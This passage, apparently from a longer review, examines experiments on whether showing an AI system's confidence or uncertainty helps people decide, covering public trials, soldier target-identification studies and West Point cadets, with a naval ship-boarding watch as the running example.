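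Another way to simplify is to rank the ships without giving probabilities. A UK proposal to simplify technical metrics by stage is based on similar reasoning. Ranking has an advantage when calibration is poor. If the software assumes the wrong base rate for the whole route, every ship's probability is wrong, but their order stays the same. Khaitan and colleagues also found, with mathematical conjectures, that stated confidence can be useful for ranking even when it is far too high. A watch with one drone and ten suspicious ships could use a ranked list to choose which to examine first.

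The watch cannot tell from the list whether to board any of the ships. The ship at the top may have a 91% chance of carrying the cargo on one day and a 30% chance on the next. Ranking also hides the gaps between ships, so the second ship could be almost as suspicious as the first or almost certainly innocent. Marking the decision threshold on the list would help, but the software would need calibrated probabilities to place it, and ranking was meant to avoid the need for them.

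## Experiments with members of the public

Most trials of uncertainty displays use volunteers or paid online participants, who judge incomes or car prices or solve puzzles with advice from a model. The most informative trials compare the display with the model's prediction alone rather than with no advice, because a good prediction usually helps by itself.

### Telling improvement from reassurance

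Researchers need to measure how often people's final answers are right, how often they accept right advice, how often they accept wrong advice, and how confident they are in their answers. Accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose people choose between two answers with the help of a model that is right 75% of the time. When shown only the model's prediction, they accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so 72.5% of their final answers are right. A new display raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points. Accuracy rises to 77.5% because people follow the model more often and it is usually right, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the model were right only half the time, the same change would leave accuracy at 65%, even though people relied on the model more.

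Many trials ask participants for an answer both before and after they see the advice, which allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to the right answer when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, since these provide little evidence of whether the person can judge the advice.

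Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this two-step design. The design differs from work on watch, where an officer may see "board" before forming any view of the ship. The review lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but cites only one study for this.

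### Does a score help more than the prediction alone?

The best evidence that showing people an AI model's uncertainty improves their decisions comes from Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. The team, from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, recruited 445 people online. Each participant answered one of three questions for 40 cases: whether a person had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course. One group had no help, another saw the model's prediction, and a third also saw how uncertain the prediction was. All participants learned the right answer after each case.

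Judging from the test statistics, the prediction raised accuracy by more than one standard deviation, and showing the uncertainty raised it by roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. The second gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), meaning that if showing the uncertainty had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 5% of the time. People who saw the uncertainty also had the best-calibrated confidence in their own answers, and took no longer to decide.

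Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had found that showing people a model's confidence did not make their final answers more accurate on a similar task. They asked 72 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. As intended, these participants relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it less when it was below 60%. Those who saw no score relied on the model about equally whatever its confidence.

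Probabilities did not clearly help in two newer trials either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues had 100 people solve puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The model was right on 60% of the puzzles. People without help solved 24.6%, and the four groups with different kinds of AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the model's probabilities did best, but the differences between the four groups could easily be due to chance. In a second trial, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Accuracy was 48.5% with the prediction alone and 47.0% with probabilities added.

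These results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials that found no benefit were small. If the true benefit were as large as the one Marusich and colleagues found, and people varied about as much, a comparison of two groups of 36, as in the 2020 trial, would detect it only about one time in five. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people in each group, so they would have been even less likely to detect it. All of these results are compatible with either a small benefit or none.

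### What people know that the model does not

Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for their result. Low confidence shows people when to doubt the model, but doubting it helps only if they have something better to rely on. Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 cases a high confidence score and gets 54 of them right, and gives the other 40 a low score and gets 24 right. A person who always follows the model gets 78 right. A person who follows it only on the high-score cases, and judges the other 40 independently, gets 76 right in total if they are correct on 55% of those 40, and 84 if they are correct on 75%. The score has the same effect on trust in both situations, but it improves accuracy only in the second situation.

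The participants in the 2020 trial resembled the person who is right 55% of the time. On their own they were right in 65% of cases, against 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. The researchers told half of the participants the marital status of the person in each case, which the model didn't have, but this made no difference. This was a weak test of extra knowledge, because including marital status in a model's training data raised its accuracy only from 83% to 84%.

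Marusich and colleagues also gave people and the model the same information. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw only the model's prediction were more accurate than the model, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. Similarly, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

People can sometimes improve on a model's answers without having extra facts if they can check its reasoning step by step, which is impossible with a bare probability. In the law school trial, a third group saw a language model's explanation of each answer. They got 72.5% of the questions right, while the model got 60%. They accepted 89% of its right answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% for people who saw only the prediction.

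The same kind of explanation did not help with the shape puzzles. People who read one corrected 16% of the model's errors, compared with 38% for people who saw probabilities, though the overall difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant. Describing a pattern of shapes in words may make it harder to check. On this evidence, the watch would gain more from a score when it also has the drone pictures, the captain's account over the radio, or some other way to test the recommendation.

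Cohen and colleagues also tested a rule for choosing between the model's answer and the person's. It took the model's answer when the gap between the model's two highest probabilities was large, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have raised accuracy on the shape puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5% among people who had seen the probabilities. The researchers devised it afterwards, so it would probably do less well on new puzzles. But the result suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that people did not use, which supports the argument for letting software apply a threshold.

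### When the score is wrong

Displaying confidence can do harm if the confidence is misleading. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 trial by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, shows this most clearly. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice came from a script that was right on half the puzzles.

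The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. The share of puzzles people got right rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with calibrated labels, and by 2 points with miscalibrated labels. (The paper's summary gives these figures as +20% and +2%.) People tended to abandon right answers when wrong advice had a high label, and to keep wrong answers when right advice had a low one.

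This is weaker evidence for calibrated scores than it appears. Advice with a calibrated score of 70% is still wrong 30% of the time, whereas the "calibrated" labels in this trial were always high for correct advice and low for wrong advice. Every participant also saw both calibrated and uncalibrated labels. Of the 15 high and low labels, 8 matched whether the advice was correct and 7 did not, so the labels overall were almost useless for judging the advice. No group saw the advice without labels, and the calibrated and uncalibrated labels came with different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. The trial does establish that people follow confident advice and discount hesitant advice, whether or not the confidence is justified. Participants also rated the advice as more useful when its label was high, while whether the label was calibrated made much less difference to their ratings.

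Hedged wording can mislead in the same way. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a game in which one player describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks it out and places it. Participants took the role of that player, who usually could not see the AI's board, and decided whether to accept each move. Only 36% of the moves were right.

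| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The researchers knew the right answers, so they were able to put hedges on the wrong moves and no others. Those hedges worked about as well as letting people see the board. No working system has that knowledge, so the fourth row is the realistic one. In that row, the hedges lowered acceptance of right moves more than of wrong ones. Of the moves that the AI hedged, 69% were wrong, but so were 64% of all the moves, so a hedge carried almost no information. People in this group also accepted slightly more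 of the unhedged wrong moves than people who saw no hedges at all, perhaps because they took the missing warning as a good sign. The differences between the second and fourth rows were not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish whether the realistic hedges did harm. They did work much worse than perfectly placed ones.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty unless asked. When asked, they were overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. An officer could easily read a statement from such a model as confident when it gives no level of confidence.

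Marusich and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their uncertainty estimates against the known answers before showing them to anyone. They stress that using their method without those answers would be reckless. A navy can check its scores on ships it has already boarded, but not on one it has yet to board. Differences in calibration may explain why some scores help and others harm, but they do not explain the null result of Zhang and colleagues, whose scores matched outcomes very well.

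### Learning from feedback

Calibration would matter less if people could learn how far to trust a confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people could learn this. Each participant watched coloured dots for a second, then saw the AI's choice of the more common colour and its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and were told the answer immediately. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. One group saw ordinary scores, and the others saw scores that were too high, too low or reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

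| Scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to adjust for scores that were too high or too low within 50 trials, which took about nine minutes. Those who saw scores that were too high judged 62% of the AI's wrong answers to be right at first, and 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to adjust for, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well.

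The conditions were unusually favourable. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, far better than the AI's uncertainty in the puzzle-piece game would have allowed. People also got immediate feedback every time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to the quality of an adviser only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

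The watch is closer to the second situation. It seldom learns what was on a ship it let go, and may wait weeks to learn whether a human source told the truth. Officers could still practise on past cases with known outcomes, as long as the software's scores behave the same way at sea as in those cases. The trials of Marusich and Zhang both gave feedback after every case, so feedback does not explain the difference between them.

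### How a machine's confidence changes people's own

An AI's confidence score can affect how sure people feel even when it doesn't change their answers. In the randomised experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed, and the shift lasted after the AI was gone. For most of them, the shift made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. An officer who has worked with a system that displays high confidence might therefore remain too confident when the system is out of order.

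Other recent trials found that confidence rose without accuracy, though they tested advice or explanations, not uncertainty displays:

- In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved shape puzzles in three stages. Seeing the model's prediction raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left confidence about the same. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 48.8%, but raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.
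- In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles before and after seeing an AI's label. Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, and it rose whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was completely wrong, the share of people's labels that matched the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%.
- In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 812 people answered hard questions about films. Access to AI advice nearly doubled their confidence. It still raised confidence considerably when they could win or lose ten cents on each answer.

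Reconsidering a question might raise confidence by itself. The three-stage study makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because confidence did not rise when people reconsidered their answers with only the prediction. The film study raises another concern. In an earlier experiment with 310 people, access to the AI's answers made people much less willing to decline to answer, even though all of the AI's answers were wrong. If advice has that effect on officers on watch, they might board or release a ship when it would be better to follow the ship or ask for another drone pass.

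However, AI support does not always make people more confident. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), a helpful AI made people's answers about long videos much more accurate, but their confidence hardly changed. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions by 48 people and found no significant change in confidence, which averaged 16.36 with AI support and 16.60 without it.

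Few trials have measured whether an uncertainty display, as opposed to AI help in general, makes people too confident. Marusich and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty. This is compatible with *As Confidence Aligns*. If people adopt the AI's confidence, an accurate confidence score should improve their self-assessment and an inflated one should worsen it.

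### Which display to use

The format of a score seems to matter less than its quality. In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a single probability with a whole distribution, and a dial with a dot plot. They found no significant difference in accuracy or response time, although they had expected the distributions and dots to work better. The format also did not affect how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Every choice had two possible answers, so format could still matter for harder choices.

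Showing more of the reasoning behind a fused estimate can backfire. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a display much like the watch's list of sources. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with the help of a model that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the model's separate results for the photographs and the specifications.

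By design, the model was right 75% of the time whether its two conclusions agreed or not, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Even so, people followed the advice more often when they could see that the conclusions agreed, including when the advice was wrong. Visible disagreement did not change their decisions. That was reasonable in this trial because disagreement did not mean the advice was more likely to be wrong, but in a real fusion system it often would.

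People who take agreement as proof are especially vulnerable to double counting. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability. For the ship, the screen would also need to warn users when sources agree but may share an origin. Their trial did not test such a warning.

Access to the evidence itself looks more promising. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues asked 208 people to check eight claims. For each claim, people saw an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50%, and 47% of those with a certainty below it. Written explanations of where the uncertainty came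 from made no difference to any of these choices.

People said they relied most on the documents, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Reading them probably helped people to spot wrong verdicts, but everyone had access to them, so the trial cannot measure how much. The explanations may also have discouraged reading. Among people without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Links to the drone pictures and shipping records may therefore be more useful to a watch than a paragraph about the software's uncertainty, provided officers have a few minutes to open them.

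### From puzzles to a watch floor

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and that about a third simulated the AI. Participants in the trials described here worked alone, usually for less than half an hour. Zhang and colleagues paid five cents for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one. Such trials cannot show what happens after months of routine warnings, or when a senior officer disagrees with the AI's output. No one in them tried to deceive the model, as a smuggler would.

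The cases also differ from those at sea. Researchers often choose cases where the model is wrong 25% to 50% of the time, to give participants enough errors to catch. On the watch's route, about 70% of the image model's flags are false alarms, and most of the ships it does not flag are innocent. People who learn to trust a model on a balanced set of cases may trust its flags too much on this route and search too little for the ships it misses.

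Finally, these trials mostly count all mistakes equally, whereas the navy in the example considers a needless boarding four times as bad as a missed cargo. Suppose the watch makes 5 needless boardings and misses 5 cargoes with one display, and makes 2 needless boardings and misses 10 cargoes with another. If a missed cargo counts as one unit of harm, the 10 mistakes with the first display do 25 units of harm and the 12 with the second do 18. The navy should choose the second, although a trial that measured only accuracy would favour the first.

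## Experiments on military identification

Unlike volunteers judging incomes or solving puzzles, people who have to tell friend from enemy often have only seconds to decide, and they can kill someone on their own side if they mistake a friend for an enemy. There have been few controlled trials of this task, and most had only a few dozen participants.

### Overall reliability and confidence in a single case

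Some of the best evidence is twenty years old and comes from aviation. Pilots often know how reliable an automated aid is overall, but not whether to follow its advice in a particular case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so wrong advice is dangerous.

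Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. One group knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other had a display of the system's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots with this display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

Both groups had advice from the same system, so the difference can be attributed to the confidence display. The participants were also experts at the task, and the researchers measured an important consequence as well as opinions about the display. Military identification differs in two ways. A pilot can feel how the aircraft responds and try something else, but a watch cannot undo the boarding of an innocent ship. An adversary may also try to deceive the system, which is not a problem with ice.

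On the ground, some armies have tested combat identification aids that send a signal to a target and wait for a reply from its transponder. The aid labels a target "friend" if it replies and "unknown" if it doesn't, so an "unknown" could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people used such an aid in a simulator. The aid's reliability varied, and the half of the participants who knew its current level adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who did not.

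The aid's reliability is harder to state correctly in the field because it depends on the base rate, as with the image model's flag. Suppose transponders fail on 10% of friends and there are no civilians. If half of the people a patrol meets are enemies, 91% of those identified as "unknown" are enemies. If only one in ten is an enemy, the figure falls to 53%. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) studied the related problem of how to build reliability information into the aid's own display.

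Wang's team measured reliance through response bias, a term from signal detection theory. The theory separates how well people tell enemies from friends (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they want before they call someone an enemy (bias, c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of enemies that a person calls enemies, F is the share of friends that the person calls enemies, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A higher c means more caution about calling a target an enemy. A display can change c without changing d′, in which case people make more of one mistake and fewer of the other but are no better at telling enemies from friends.

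### Threat estimates in augmented reality

The US Army is developing headsets that draw a box around a possible target and could add an estimate of the threat. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested such estimates on 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality. The analysis excluded four soldiers for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data, and three because eye tracking suggested they were drowsy, leaving 29.

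In each trial, a simulated soldier walked towards the participant along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage whether the soldier was a friend or an enemy. Some uniforms had a pure friendly or enemy pattern, and others mixed the two in proportions of 65 to 35 or 51 to 49. Participants also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

Every participant used three displays:

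- a plain box around the target
- the box with a bar that filled up from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy"
- the box with a row of ten dots that filled up in the same way

The bar showing the estimate changed ten times a second, and its fluctuations were meant to convey uncertainty. The researchers took this idea from hypothetical outcome plots, animations in which each frame shows one value that could be true. As the target came closer, the estimate became more accurate and fluctuated less.

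The researchers expected both estimates to make soldiers more accurate, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that the type of display affected the overall error rate, which depended much more on the target. Soldiers misidentified 27% of pure patterns, 30% of the 65-35 mixtures and 48% of the near-even ones. They misidentified 40% of the targets that started far away and 30% of those that started near.

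The displays did seem to affect which mistakes soldiers made. When the camouflage was clear, soldiers usually hesitated to call a target an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to military training to avoid friendly fire. Few of their "enemy" calls were wrong, and more of their "friend" calls were. With clear targets that started far away, this difference disappeared when soldiers saw either estimate:

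| Clear targets | Display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friend" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Plain box | 10% | 34% |
| Near | Bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near | Dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far | Plain box | 18% | 38% |
| Far | Bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far | Dots | 33% | 37% |

Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the target well, which is reasonable if the estimate is good. But the change could make friendly fire more likely, since more of the "enemy" calls were wrong and the "friend" calls hardly improved.

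A rough calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose 100 clear, distant targets include 50 friends and 50 enemies. The error rates in the table then imply these results:

| | Plain box | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies called enemies | 22 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Friends called enemies | 5 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| All mistakes | 33 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Bias c falls from about 0.7 to 0.2, so the soldiers are much less cautious about calling someone an enemy. Sensitivity d′ falls from about 1.1 to 0.8, though the trial was too small to establish a real fall. If calling a friend an enemy is four times as bad as missing an enemy, the harm rises from 48 units to 77, although the number of mistakes is almost the same.

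The evidence for the change in caution is weak. The error rate for "enemy" calls on these targets could plausibly lie between 20% and 47% with dots, and between 6% and 34% with the plain box. Gardony and colleagues compared "enemy" and "friend" calls separately for each display and found a difference with the box but none with the estimates. They did not report a test of whether the displays differed from each other. Even with the box, the interval for the difference just includes zero.

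The published figures also contain mistakes. For the bar and distant targets, the paper gives an error rate of 39% for "enemy" calls with a 95% interval of 1% to 22%, which does not contain 39%. The same interval appears for near targets with the plain box, so it may have been copied by mistake. The 39% fits the text and the reported difference of zero between the two kinds of call. But if the interval were right and the 39% wrong, the bar would not have removed the soldiers' caution at all.

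A programming fault also delayed responses to distant targets by a varying amount, typically about a second. This was a large delay relative to the average response time of 3.3 seconds, so the researchers left speed out of the analysis. The trial therefore cannot show whether the estimates helped soldiers decide faster, which is one of the main reasons to build such a system. If the delay was the same for all three displays, it would not explain the difference in caution between them.

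Quick answers may help explain why accuracy did not improve. The typical soldier answered in 3.3 seconds. A person walking briskly covers about six metres in that time, so a distant target was still almost 70 metres away, when the estimate was least accurate. Soldiers who waited would have had a better estimate, but also a better view of the uniform. The researchers had encouraged speed with points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first. In their earlier version of the task, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average.

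The experiment also could not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. The plain box used for comparison gave no advice, so the bar and dots added both a threat estimate and an indication of its uncertainty. A steady "enemy" label might have reduced the soldiers' caution even more. In that case, the fluctuating display would be safer than the label, even though it did worse than the plain box.

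Headsets can also mark a threat in the wrong place. In a US Army experiment, Graybeal and colleagues had soldiers search scenes without help, with perfect visual cues, and with cues that pointed slightly away from the threat. Cues helped a great deal, but less when they were imprecise. A small marker suggests an exact position even when the sensor provides only a rough direction. A wider marker would show this uncertainty more accurately, but would leave the soldier a larger area to search.

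### Probabilities on a tactical map

A commander usually sees targets as symbols on a map, often many at once. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (Rocca, Ayanwale and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of adding probabilities to such symbols. In one, a label next to each symbol gave the probability that the system had identified the target correctly. In the other, the user saw a dot and had to move the pointer over it to read the details. Army simulation software generated a battle on the map and paused at decision points so the researchers could test what users knew.

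Labels produced the highest situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what was happening on the map. The researchers point out that users with labels could not miss the probabilities, whereas users with dots had to take an extra action to see them. This result is useful to designers because a warning does not help users who never open it. Labelling every symbol on a crowded map might still produce the clutter that Chung and Wark warn about.

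Rocca and colleagues conclude that leaders who see uncertainty can make sounder decisions, but the result they report is only about awareness. An officer could correctly remember that a target has a 70% chance of being hostile and still fire when the threshold should be 80%. Rocca and colleagues also acknowledge that they had few users and only two designs. The paper came out of a conference for student projects, where it won third place among the best papers, according to West Point's *2025 GEN Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference* (2025). It is best read as a test of a method that a larger trial could use.

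### West Point cadets and the public

A much larger experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested whether future officers accept wrong advice as readily as other young people do. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public. The public data came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). To make the groups more alike, the researchers used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

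Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. The first five were easier. In the hardest rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

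After most answers, participants received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not make changes. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

They also varied what they called the adviser's confidence. The high-confidence adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, while the low-confidence adviser was still being tested and trained. This describes the adviser's history and is not a probability for the aircraft on the screen. It resembles what McGuirl and Sarter's first group of pilots knew about their system, and doesn't help anyone decide which pieces of advice to doubt. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) could mislead readers by describing cadets as looking at the tool's own confidence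 indicators.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public, and paid more attention to the description of testing:

| Advice | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper does not explain why its summary statistics give rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

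Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to testing as a sign of justified confidence, meaning trust that matches how accurate a system really is. Testing is a sensible reason to trust an adviser, but in this experiment the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of its description, so an adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more likely to be right. The result shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, but not that they can tell whether the claim is justified.

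In the larger public sample, which included all ages and levels of education, people did change their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested. The 702 younger people showed no such effect, perhaps partly because their sample was smaller. Neither the cadets nor this younger group treated AI advice very differently from human advice, so much of the apparent automation bias here may be a general response to advice.

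### How often wrong advice prevailed

Kahn and colleagues based their main comparison on AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

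The difference between cadets and the public in resisting wrong advice may be even larger. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead just those whose first answer was right. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they did about as well in the easier timed rounds, wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's. These figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

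That comparison also suggests a less worrying explanation for the public's behaviour. Someone who is right 52% of the time when choosing between two answers barely does better than a coin toss, so they have good reason to accept advice from almost anyone who might know more. The cadets could often see the answer for themselves. In the researchers' statistical model, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts against this explanation, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

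The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is right. They conclude that it was more common than automation bias, and that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more likely to accept correct advice.

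This figure has a serious problem. The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. Yet it includes 1,592 trials from the public, who had only about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include nearly all of those rounds, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, was told by the AI that it was an enemy and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. If about half of the advice was right, that would explain why the figure is close to half in both groups, and the figure would be weak evidence of distrust of algorithms.

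People who rarely change their minds will resist bad advice, but may also miss out on good advice. To show that cadets rely on AI more appropriately, the study would also need to report relative AI reliance, which counts only people who started out wrong. Without that measure, it shows only that cadets were harder to mislead, which may be because they judge advice better or because they are more confident in their own answers.

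### Training as an explanation

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training may explain the difference, but note that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, scoring an average of 0.53 on a knowledge scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the public. They were enthusiastic about AI's uses, but on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

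The groups differed in many other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public group, and more cadets studied science or engineering. The cadets were all in one country and received a little course credit for taking part. The surveys were also three years apart, and in that time ChatGPT made AI advice familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But experience with chatbots could still affect how people treat the advice.

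In the statistical model, a person's AI background did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that teaching people about AI protects them, but does not rule it out, because a linear model can miss a curved relationship. Horowitz and Kahn had found such a curve in the full public survey, resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. An experiment would provide much better evidence if it gave AI training to a random half of a class and tested everyone before the other half received it.

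### From simulations to operations

Simulations, like the civilian trials, usually have a more even mix of cases than real operations, which can hide the harm from a change in caution. If only 50 of 1,000 distant people were enemies, then at the same rough rates for plain boxes and dots, soldiers using the box would identify 22 enemies and mistake 95 friends for enemies. Soldiers using the dots would identify 29 enemies and mistake 266 friends. These numbers are not a forecast, because soldiers would probably become more cautious if enemies were so rare.

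Frequent wrong advice in a trial may also keep people wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' survey covered ten aircraft and took about 12 minutes, so it could not reproduce this effect. It also could not test whether people overlook a threat because the system raised no alarm.

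Cadets are a sensible group for studying future officers, but most have not yet identified aircraft or ships as part of their job. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is probably not representative of the US military today. More experienced officers may know which mistakes a sensor tends to make, and may also have habits that a new display cannot easily change. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, other services and people later in their careers.

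People on duty also don't decide alone. Their procedures might require them to follow the system unless they can prove it wrong, or a commander might want an answer before anyone has checked. Kahn and colleagues point out that such procedures could lead staff to trust an algorithm too much even if no individual is prone to automation bias, so they suggest experiments with teams.

These trials also provide few measurements of reassurance. Gardony and colleagues inferred trust from the soldiers' answers, and Kahn and colleagues recorded whether people changed their answers. Neither team reported how sure participants were of each identification.

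In a trial closer to the watch's task, experienced officers would assess a series of mostly innocent ships and say how sure they were each time. A needless boarding would count as four times as bad as a missed cargo. All the officers would receive the same recommendations, but only some would see the probability and the threshold. The number of officers needed would be a difficulty. If showing the probability and threshold improved performance by a quarter of a standard deviation, about what Marusich and colleagues found with the public, a simple comparison would need about 250 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having each officer use both displays on many different ships would reduce that number considerably, but what officers learned from one display could affect how they used the other.

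## Studies of intelligence analysts and senior officials

*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested how well 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets understood uncertainty expressed in words and in graphics. Each participant saw three charts of 12 people with possible links to an insurgent group, and estimated the chance that each person belonged to it. One chart labelled each link with a phrase such as "highly likely". The other two showed the likelihood of each link by the darkness or thickness of a line.

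The phrases were the seven British terms plus the American "roughly even chance". The researchers gave participants no table of official meanings and did not tell them whether a darker or thicker line meant a higher probability. Most assumed that it did (81% for darkness and 93% for thickness). Four of the 12 links in each chart were repeats, so the researchers could check whether people gave the same answer twice.

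| Format | Sensitivity (ideal is 1) | Same answer to a repeated link | Average gap between highest and lowest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.80 | 84% | 64 points |
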